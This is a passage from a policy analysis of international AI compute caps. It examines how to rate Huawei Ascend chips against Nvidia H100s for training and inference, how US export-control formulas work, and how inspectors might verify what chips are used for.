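| MIRI draft | Unmonitored hardware | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | 0.76 by arithmetic, 1.6 by memory |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training runs | 10²⁵ operations | No conversion needed |
| Miotti and colleagues | Training runs; processing speed | 10²⁷ operations; 10¹⁹ per second | By peak speed, for the second limit |
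| Aguirre | Training runs; processing speed | 10²⁷ operations; 10²⁰ per second | By peak speed, for the second limit |
| Continuations | New data centers | Gigawatts | By power use |

A power limit implicitly sets a conversion rate between chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put a site with 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a Huawei site at Horinger with about 112,000 Ascend chips and 170 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. A gigawatt limit would therefore count an Ascend chip as roughly 1.5 H100s, regardless of the workload.

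"Compute cap" can also mean a limit on training runs rather than on the hardware a state owns. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would ban developing AI systems with more than a certain amount of compute.

### A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents

A hypothetical treaty caps each of two states at 100,000 H100-equivalents of hardware. One state owns H100s, and the other owns Ascend chips with a training ratio of 0.4 and an inference ratio of 0.9. These are round numbers, but the inference ratio is 2.25 times the training ratio, which is within the estimated range of 2 to 3 for a 910C compared with an H100-class chip that trains mostly in FP8.

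If *C* is the cap, *q* the rating in the treaty and *R* the true ratio for a type of work, the Ascend state may hold *C*/*q* chips, and they do the work of

$$\frac{C \times R}{q}$$

H100s. The last two columns of the table assume that the whole fleet does only one kind of work.

| Rating of an Ascend chip | Ascend chips allowed | Worth in training (H100s) | Worth in inference (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
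| 0.4 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 225,000 |
| 0.6 | 166,667 | 66,667 | 150,000 |
| 0.76 (peak arithmetic) | 131,579 | 52,632 | 118,421 |
| 0.9 | 111,111 | 44,444 | 100,000 |

At a rating of 0.4, the two states are equal in training, but the Ascend state has more than twice the Nvidia state's inference capacity, so it could serve more users or run more AI agents. At a rating of 0.9, they are equal in inference, but the Ascend state has less than half the Nvidia state's training capacity. At any rating in between, the Nvidia state leads in training and the Ascend state leads in inference.

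A rating of 0.6, the geometric mean of 0.4 and 0.9, makes the two errors equal. The Ascend state then has two thirds of its rival's capacity in training and one and a half times as much in inference. Even the best single rating is wrong by a factor equal to the square root of the divergence, which is 1.4 to 1.7 for a divergence of 2 to 3. If both sides train in BF16, where the estimated divergence is 1.2 to 1.8, the factor is 1.1 to 1.3.

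Fleets of this size already exist. Huawei's Horinger site has about 104,700 910Cs and 7,700 910Bs, and Epoch AI counts the whole site as 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would put it well under the cap. With the ratios in the example, its 910Cs alone would equal 42,000 H100s in training or 94,000 in inference. Any of the four limits in the table could bind within a year, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026.

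A cap would give each side a reason to argue for a low rating of its own chips. A lower rating lets China hold more Ascends, so Chinese negotiators would cite results from large training runs, while American negotiators would cite Huawei's own inference tests. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If the example's ratios are right, a rating based on peak arithmetic would give the state using Ascends little more than half its rival's training capacity, and China could reasonably describe that as permanent second place.

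### When one ratio is exact

Apart from the case where the training and inference ratios are equal, one ratio is exact only when both sides do the same mix of work. To find it, let *f* be the share of its time that an H100 spends on inference. In one hour, the H100 does *f* hours of inference and 1 − *f* hours of training. An Ascend chip needs *f*/0.9 hours for the same inference and (1 − *f*)/0.4 hours for the same training. Its combined ratio is one hour divided by the total:

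$$R_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{f}{0.9} + \dfrac{1-f}{0.4}}$$

For *f* = 0.5, the ratio is 1/(0.556 + 1.25) = 0.554. For *f* = 0.8, it is 1/(0.889 + 0.5) = 0.72.

| H100's time spent on inference | Combined ratio | Ascend chips allowed | Ascend chip's time spent on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.554 | 180,556 | 31% |
| 60% | 0.600 | 166,667 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.720 | 138,889 | 64% |

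The compromise rating of 0.6 is therefore exact for a workload in which H100s spend 60 percent of their time on inference, and the peak-arithmetic rating of 0.76 is exact for one in which they spend about 85 percent. If H100s split their time evenly between training and inference, a simple average of the training and inference ratios would be 0.65. That overrates the Ascend chip by 17 percent, because the chip would spend more than half its time on training, where its ratio is lower.

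The last column could confuse an inspector, because two states that train equally large models and serve equally many users would report different schedules. H100s would spend half their time on inference, and Ascends less than a third. If the treaty required both states to divide their chips' time in the same way, the states would do different mixes of work, and the combined ratio would no longer be exact.

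The rating also becomes inaccurate when the mix of training and inference changes. If the treaty uses a ratio of 0.554 and both states later devote all their chips to training, the Ascend state's 180,556 chips do the work of 72,222 H100s, while its rival has 100,000. If both switch entirely to inference, the Ascend fleet does the work of 162,500 H100s. A state could gain or lose more than a quarter of its relative capacity without either state buying a chip.

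A state that owns both kinds of chip can take advantage of the rating immediately. If each Ascend counts as 0.554 of an H100, a state with 50,000 H100s and 90,278 Ascends is exactly at the cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It can train on the H100s and run its models on the Ascends, as many Chinese companies already do. This gives it the equivalent of 50,000 H100s for training and 81,250 for inference, while a state with only H100s that splits them evenly has 50,000 for each. The mixed fleet can do 31 percent more work than the cap is supposed to allow, even though the rating is exact for a state with only Ascends and an evenly split workload.

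### The case for one ratio

The best argument for a single rating is that inspectors can apply it. The MIRI draft requires states to register the location, type and quantity of their chips, with serial numbers where available, and to update the register at least every 90 days. With one rating per chip model, anyone can calculate total compute from that register. Checking what the chips are doing is much more intrusive, and their use can change within hours. The draft's methods for checking use include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and repeating declared workloads to see whether the results match.

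A rating taken from a specification sheet is also harder to manipulate than one from a performance test. A state that wanted a low rating could submit badly tuned software, which can make a large difference. In published results for the Ascend 910C, the Shenzhen institute's software trained a model about three times as fast as the open-source recipe it started from, on the same chips.

Supporters of a single ratio can also argue that the divergence is too small to detect given measurement error. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification may be too imprecise to detect an amount of compute that is tiny compared with the world total, and that small differences in compute tend to mean small differences in model performance. Even counting chips is difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2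 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and estimate that about a million, or 5 percent, would remain unaccounted for after further work. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its count of 910Cs at Horinger by 11 percent.

This argument works if the divergence is close to 1.2, because the best single rating is then wrong by only about 10 percent. The divergence could be that small if both sides train in BF16. The argument doesn't work if the divergence is 2 to 3, because the error is then 40 to 70 percent, several times larger than the errors in counting chips. The size of the divergence is uncertain, which is a reason to review ratings regularly rather than to assume that training and inference have the same rating.

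Finally, a cap meant to limit only training could use the training ratio and ignore inference. In the example, a rating of 0.4 gives the two states equal training capacity, and the Ascend state's extra inference capacity is outside the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues focus on training for a similar reason. They judged that the models available in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference.

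That judgment is about models that are now more than a year old. Scher and colleagues themselves write that once a model can automate much of AI development, an agreement has to control inference as well as training. Continuations favors a limit on data center capacity partly because AI systems that improve themselves would need so much of it. For anyone with this concern, it is a serious flaw that a cap of 100,000 H100s allows an Ascend fleet worth 225,000 in inference.

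Reinforcement learning is a problem even for a cap that covers only training, because the model spends much of the run generating answers. In a hypothetical run, H100s would spend 70 percent of their time generating answers and 30 percent updating the model. With the example's ratios, an Ascend chip would do 0.65 of an H100's work in that run. The 250,000 chips allowed at a rating of 0.4 would then do the work of about 164,000 H100s in a type of training the cap is supposed to cover.

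### The case against one ratio

Chipmakers can design around a single rating. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Nvidia made the H800 comply with the 2022 US export rules by slowing the chip's connections while leaving the silicon basically unchanged. US regulators later added limits on performance per unit of chip area and on the bandwidth of separately sold memory. A treaty would probably need similar amendments, and the state that benefited from the loophole would have to agree to each one.

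If a cap rates only arithmetic, the obvious way around it is to add memory. For example, Nvidia's H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but six stacks of newer memory instead of five, which makes it better at inference, according to IFP, an American think tank. A cap based on TPP would count the two chips as equal.

The gap is wider for Huawei's 950DT, which has about half an H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. At a rating of 0.51, a state could hold 196,000 of them under the cap. On paper, they would do the work of about 233,000 H100s when memory bandwidth limits decode. A treaty of this kind would reward more designs like the 950DT, although Huawei designed it for its customers rather than for a treaty.

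People may also apply a ratio measured on one kind of work to another, especially if they are used to quoting a single number. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire argues against selling H200s to China, writing that the H200 is "far better at AI training" than any other chip available there and citing as evidence DeepSeek's reported finding that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. But the press reports that gave the 60 percent figure described it as an inference result.

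The figure changes twice more in the same article. McGuire later calls the H100 "60 percent better" than the 910C, which implies a ratio of 0.625 instead of 0.60, and writes in an appendix that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H200, which has more memory bandwidth than the H100. McGuire recognizes in another appendix that memory bandwidth often matters more than TPP for inference, while training needs both.

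McGuire's claim about training is probably still correct. Estimates from large training runs put the 910C at 0.31 to 0.44 of an H800's performance, which would have supported the claim better than the inference figure does. In a treaty, though, using an inference ratio for training would change how many chips a state could own. If negotiators set a training cap using 0.6 when the true training ratio was 0.4, a state using Ascend chips would get a third less training capacity than the negotiators intended.

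## Separate ratings for training and inference

Rating each chip separately for training and inference does not by itself make a compute cap fairer. An accelerator can switch between the two, so if both ratings apply to every chip a state owns, only the stricter limit restricts how many chips the state may have. A second rating matters only if training and inference have different ceilings, or if states assign each chip to one use and inspectors can check that it is used only for that.

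A treaty could set separate ceilings for training and inference, limit several hardware properties, combine the two ratings in one weighted index, or limit training instead of hardware. The table applies these designs to the earlier example, in which an Ascend chip does 0.4 of an H100's work in training and 0.9 in inference, and the rival state has 100,000 H100s.

| Design | Ascend chips allowed | Worth in training (H100s) | Worth in inference (H100s) | What inspectors must check |
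|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ceilings of 100,000, both on all chips | 111,111 | 44,444 | 100,000 | Number of chips |
| Ceilings of 100,000 (training) and 150,000 (inference), both on all chips | 166,667 | 66,667 | 150,000 | Number of chips |
| Two ceilings of 50,000, each chip assigned to one job | 180,556 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Number and use of chips |
| Limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links | 104,688 | 41,875 | 94,219 | Number and specifications |
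| One index, equal weights | 153,846 | 61,538 | 138,462 | Number of chips |
| Limit on training only | No limit | Set by the treaty | No limit | Use of chips |

In the row for assigned chips, the state has both capacities at once. In the other rows with numbers, each capacity is what the state would have if its whole fleet did only that kind of work.

### Two ceilings

Let *T* be the ceiling for training and *I* the ceiling for inference, both in H100s. If both apply to the whole stock, a state with one type of chip may hold

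$$N = \min\left(\frac{T}{R_{\text{training}}},\; \frac{I}{R_{\text{inference}}}\right)$$

With both ceilings at 100,000, the training ceiling would allow 250,000 Ascend chips and the inference ceiling 111,111. The state can therefore have only 111,111, the same number a single rating of 0.9 would allow. Its fleet is worth 44,444 H100s in training, less than half the training ceiling, but it can't add chips without exceeding the inference ceiling.

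Raising the inference ceiling to 150,000 lifts the limit to 166,667 chips, the same number that the compromise rating of 0.6 allowed. For a state with one type of chip, two ceilings on the whole stock always have the same effect as some single rating. The advantage of two ceilings is that no fleet can exceed the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in training or 150,000 in inference, even if a company later designs a chip with a very different balance between the two.

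Separate ratings also favor states that own both kinds of chip. A fleet of 60,000 H100s and 100,000 Ascends reaches both ceilings exactly. A state with only H100s can reach only 100,000 in inference, and a state with only Ascends can reach only 66,667 in training. Chinese companies already own both kinds, so American negotiators might object.

Assigning each chip to either training or inference avoids these problems on paper. Suppose a treaty allows each state the equivalent of 50,000 H100s for training and another 50,000 for inference. The state using Ascend chips may then have 125,000 for training and 55,556 for inference. The total of 180,556 is the same as the mixed-workload formula gave for an even split, but the treaty enforces the split that the formula only assumed, so the two states have equal capacity for both kinds of work.

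China and the United States would not gain equally from cheating. In the earlier example, 180,556 Ascends are worth 72,222 H100s if all of them train and 162,500 if all of them run inference, while the rival's fleet is worth 100,000 either way. China would therefore have more reason to fear hidden training, and the United States to fear hidden inference.

Arms control offers a precedent for setting a separate ceiling for each class. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact each to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Negotiators didn't have to agree on how many tanks equaled one helicopter, and an old tank counted as much as a new one.

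The treaty's weapon classes worked because a tank cannot do a helicopter's job. Trainer aircraft that could also fight were harder to classify, and states could remove certain models from the combat aircraft count only after disarming them under agreed procedures. The equivalent for AI would be to physically alter inference chips so that they can no longer be used in large training runs.

### Limits on several hardware properties

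A treaty could instead add up figures from specification sheets. Suppose it limits each state's total arithmetic, memory bandwidth and link speed to those of 100,000 H100s. The arithmetic limit would allow a state 131,516 910Cs, the link speed limit 114,796 and the memory bandwidth limit 104,688. The state would have to meet all three limits, so it could hold at most 104,688.

This design removes the incentive to add memory to a chip with modest arithmetic. A cap on arithmetic alone would allow nearly 200,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, but the limit on memory bandwidth would cut that to 83,750. The limit on link speed would cut it to about 45,000, because each chip can send about 1 TB/s into the network, more than twice the H100's 450 GB/s. A state with 45,000 950DTs would have less than a quarter of its rival's arithmetic. Switching to the 950PR would not help, because it has slower memory but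 the same links. Huawei would therefore have a reason to slow the links, even if its customers preferred faster ones.

US export rules are the closest working example. They set thresholds for individual chips rather than a total for a country, so they don't need an equivalence ratio, but officials have had to decide which properties matter. The main one is TPP, which the MIRI draft also uses. The Commerce Department's export control agency set out the full formula in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

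$$\text{TPP} = \sum_{\text{processing units}} 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each of these operations is a multiplication followed by an addition. The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication. A TPP of 4,800 can mean 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits or 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. A 910C has the same TPP in BF16 and INT8 because INT8 uses half as many bits but runs twice as fast. TPP therefore doesn't reflect the chip's lack of FP8, which is the best-understood reason for its lower training ratio.

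The agency defines peak speed as the highest value the manufacturer claims. This works for export control because companies like to advertise fast chips, but a cap would give them a reason to claim less. A treaty would also have to specify which arithmetic units count. CSET found that this choice had raised Huawei's published figure.

In the 2023 rule, the strictest controls covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density was 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimeters. A second tier covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The density thresholds keep buyers from replacing one banned chip with several small ones that use equally advanced technology. A cap on a state's total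 compute would not need them, because every small chip would count toward the total.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later revised the entry with the strictest thresholds, but TPP remains in use. As of August 2026, the regulations as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile required exporters to state the total TPP of the chips in a license application.

### The H20

Nvidia's H20 shows what a rule based on arithmetic can miss. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it as a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia introduced for China in 2023. Its peak is 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 2.9, just under 3.2, so the chip fell outside both tiers.

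Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast, at 4 TB/s compared with the H100's 3.35 TB/s. On paper, the H20 has 1.19 times the H100's memory bandwidth but only 0.15 times its arithmetic speed. *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 policy paper from IFP, says the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 in inference but not particularly fast in training. If the training ratio is 0.15 and the inference ratio is 1.2, the divergence is 8, far larger than the 2 to 3 estimated for the 910C. Separate ratings would therefore matter even if all chips were Nvidia's.

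The H20's 20 percent advantage over the H100 is almost exactly the ratio of their memory bandwidths, so it probably describes decode. Prefill is limited by arithmetic, and there the H20 should do only about 0.15 times as much work as an H100. The H100 throughput used in Huawei's serving comparison implies an overall ratio of about 0.17 for a request with a 4,096-token prompt and a 256-token answer, and about 0.97 for one with a 1,000-token prompt and a 10,000-token answer. The H20 would therefore need separate ratings for prefill and decode, while a single inference rating works for the 910C because both of its ratios are close to 0.9.

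IFP estimated that Chinese companies had about a million H20s and had ordered 1.3 million more, worth over $16 billion. The new order would have equaled about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput, or 1.56 million in memory-bound decode.

IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. Officials could control any data center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory if they already controlled that memory when it was sold separately, or they could add memory bandwidth as a parameter alongside TPP and performance density. IFP considered the first simpler, since the thresholds already existed, and the second more flexible.

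The government soon restricted chip exports based on bandwidth. On April 9, 2025, officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any chip matching its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to the company's statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025). Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), a law firm's client alert, concluded that the agency had apparently imposed the requirement through private letters to Nvidia and AMD.

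A treaty could not copy that criterion, because Nvidia's statement gives no formula for the "combination". Another manufacturer could not have worked out whether a chip with slower memory and faster links was covered. The policy was also short-lived. TrendForce reported in August 2025 that the government had granted licenses for the H20 two days after Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump.

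### The 2026 rule for H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets limits on both arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. Since January 15, 2026, officials have reviewed exports to China case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and if other conditions are met. They presume denial for more powerful chips. The limits equal 1.3 H100s of arithmetic and 1.9 H100s of memory bandwidth, which is high enough to include the agency's two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

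The 2026 rule requires a chip to stay below both of its limits, so weakening one property does not help a chip that exceeds the limit on the other. This avoids a mistake in the 2022 rules, which covered only chips that exceeded both an arithmetic threshold and a link-speed threshold, so Nvidia could exempt the H800 by slowing its links.

The agency's definition of memory bandwidth requires exporters to count traffic to all memory chips, inside or outside the package. If a chip reaches some of its memory over a network link, they must count that traffic as either memory or interconnect bandwidth, so a designer can't hide it by moving the memory elsewhere. Interconnect bandwidth excludes traffic within a package, so the link between the two dies of a 910C would not count toward it.

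The US rule requires an independent laboratory, headquartered in the United States, to confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity before each shipment. The laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip. A treaty could use the same method, although China would presumably want a laboratory that both sides trust. These tests would not measure how well a chip trains or serves a model.

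The rule also limits the total TPP of a product shipped to China to half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers. Because this limit compares each product only with itself, it doesn't depend on how officials rate one chip against another. A cap on two states that use different chips can't avoid comparing chips this way.

### One index with weights

Negotiators could turn the two ratings into one number by deciding how much each kind of work matters. If *w* is the weight on training, the Ascend chip's rating is

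$$q = 0.4w + 0.9(1-w)$$

With equal weights, the rating is 0.65 and a state may hold 153,846 chips. If negotiators care four times as much about training, *w* is 0.8, the rating falls to 0.5 and the number of chips rises to 200,000. The index is still a single rating, so it has the same errors when states do different mixes of work. But the weights make the reason for the rating explicit, and as inference becomes more important, the parties could change them without retesting every chip. They would also argue about the weights, since raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30 percent to the Ascend fleet.

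Export officials have used a weighted index before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced Adjusted Peak Performance, which the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, had agreed on in December 2005. The index multiplies a computer's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for non-vector processors. A vector machine therefore counts three times as much as a non-vector machine with the same peak speed.

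The agency described 0.3 as a rough approximation of relative performance over a representative range of applications, which is close to an equivalence ratio. A treaty could similarly multiply the 910C's peak-arithmetic rating of 0.76 by 0.53 to get the example ratio of 0.4 for training, or by 1.18 to get 0.9 for inference. The 2006 formula had only one weight per type of processor because officials were interested in one broad kind of work, scientific computing.

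Officials left arithmetic on short numbers out of Adjusted Peak Performance because it could overstate a machine's scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. AI now relies on that kind of arithmetic, in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so the index is a poor measure of an AI chip's performance. In the 2023 rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the index for computers and used Total Processing Performance (TPP) for AI chips. The control level for computers had by then risen from 0.75 to 70 weighted TFLOPS, a factor of 93.

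Officials had also considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that all the alternatives were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. Twenty years later, the same agency defines both kinds of bandwidth and requires exporters to report them. This weakens the old objection, at least for chips whose makers want permission to sell them. Huawei has no such incentive, so a treaty would have to oblige it to disclose the figures.

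### Limits on training instead of hardware

A limit on the total operations in a training run needs no rating, but inspectors may find it easier to measure how long chips were in use. They would then need a training ratio to convert chip time into operations. At 343 TFLOPS of useful work per chip, the rate DeepSeek achieved when training V3, H800s need about 33,700 chip-days for 10²⁴ operations. Ascend chips with a training ratio of 0.4 need about 84,400. The inference ratio isn't needed, so the parties would have to settle only one disputed number instead of two.

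US rules already restrict some uses of chips as well as their sale. One rule forbids sending certain chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", which in practice limits how many can work together. IFP calculated that a data center would count as a supercomputer once it held about 2,700 H20s, so the buyers of 1.3 million would have needed about 500 separate sites to stay below that threshold.

The rule was hard to enforce. IFP suspected that the Chinese company Tencent had already broken it by training its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. IFP calculated that training the model on a cluster small enough to be legal would have taken at least four months, but Tencent had not published the actual duration, so IFP couldn't prove a violation.

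In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from getting around restrictions by using data centers in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a license is now required for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The control depends on who the customer is and how much computing power they get. Enforcing a treaty limit on training would also require establishing what the customer uses that power for.

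### Can inspectors tell training from inference?

If an operator isn't disguising its work, training and inference look different from outside the chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange gradients at regular intervals, their power use tends to rise and fall together, and the system saves checkpoints. In inference, requests arrive irregularly, the chips send back text, and the parameters stay the same. It is harder to determine whether an operator could make training look like inference.

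Training and inference differ most in network traffic. The 160 chips in Huawei's decode test generated about 311,000 tokens per second in total, which is 1.2 MB/s of outgoing text at four bytes per token. To train a model of the same size together with another group, the chips would have to exchange gradients for 671 billion parameters, or 1.3 TB at 16 bits. A single exchange would take twelve days over a connection just fast enough to carry the text. Even if the connection were 100 times as fast, to allow for prompts and images, the exchange would take three hours, whereas a training step normally takes seconds.

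A treaty could divide inference chips into groups with fast links inside and a slow, monitored connection to the outside. This resembles the bandwidth restriction in the MIRI draft. Each group would have to contain whole serving systems, because prefill chips send large caches to decode chips. The arrangement would suit Huawei's supernodes, which already group 384 chips together.

This would slow cheating but not prevent it. Developers can let each group train separately for many steps before combining the results, and can compress what they send. A single group can also train a fairly large model. Training in BF16 at 30 percent utilization, 384 910Cs would complete 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run, in about four and a half months. Smaller groups would take longer but would be less useful for serving the largest models.

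Inspectors could also check memory. A monitoring device might compute a short digital fingerprint of a model's parameters at random times, and an unchanged fingerprint would mean nobody had trained that copy. The check would have to cover all of the chip's memory, because an operator could leave the declared model untouched and train a second one beside it.

Another method is to repeat a random sample of declared requests on a trusted machine and compare the answers, then check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' time. That second step depends on the speed of the service. In Huawei's tests, a 910C generated 3.6 times as much text when each token could take up to 50 milliseconds instead of 15. Inspectors would therefore have to time the answers as well as count them, because an operator who declared the faster service but ran the slower one could produce the same amount of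 text with 28 percent of the chips and train on the rest.

In their 2025 report on verification, Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent approaches that use security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. They thought that together these could eventually let states check compliance without revealing secrets, but noted that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. A treaty signed today could rely on chip counts and specifications much sooner than on workload checks.

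Imperfect checks may still be enough for a cap that assigns each chip to training or inference. If inspectors missed that a tenth of the inference chips were being used for training, the Nvidia state in the example would gain 5,000 H100s of training capacity, or 10 percent. The Ascend state would gain the equivalent of 2,222 H100s, or 4 percent. Both errors are much smaller than the 40 to 70 percent error of the best single rating when the divergence is 2 to 3. But the checks would have to keep the hidden share that low, and nobody has demonstrated such checks on a large cluster.

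### Reinforcement learning

Some work involves both training and inference, so even with perfect monitoring it would be unclear how to classify it. Fine-tuning that updates all of a model's parameters, as in the Shenzhen institute's work on DeepSeek-V4, is plainly training. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because most of its computing time now goes into generating answers. As Tech Buzz China points out, many independent copies of the model can do this, so it suits the same chips as an ordinary inference service.

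Suppose the treaty classifies chips by what they are physically doing, and a training run uses 70 percent of its H100s to generate answers and 30 percent to update the model. If each state is allowed 50,000 H100s' worth of chips in each class, it could put its whole inference allowance into the run and add 21,429 H100s' worth from its training allowance, for a total of 71,429. That is well above the training ceiling. Both states could do this equally because each class has its own rating, so the treaty would still be fair, but it would limit training less than it appeared to.

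The treaty could instead count the entire run as training. Applying the training ratio of 0.4 would then underrate the Ascend chip, which would do 0.65 of an H100's work in this run. Adding a third class with its own rating would not fit every run, because the correct rating depends on the share of time H100s would spend generating answers. It would be 0.55 if that share were half and 0.80 if it were 90 percent.

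Inspectors could recognize some reinforcement learning by the regular transfers of new parameters to the chips generating answers, since an ordinary service may keep the same model for weeks. Sending 671 GB of new parameters through the slow connection described above, at 100 times the text rate, would take an hour and a half. A developer could tolerate this delay by generating many answers between updates, although those answers would come from a slightly outdated model.

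No such signal exists when a company saves a finished model's output and trains on it later. IFP lists this synthetic data as one reason inference chips have become important for developing new models. The chips do the same work whether a customer reads the output or a developer saves it for training. To count that work as training, inspectors would have to track the text after it left the data center.
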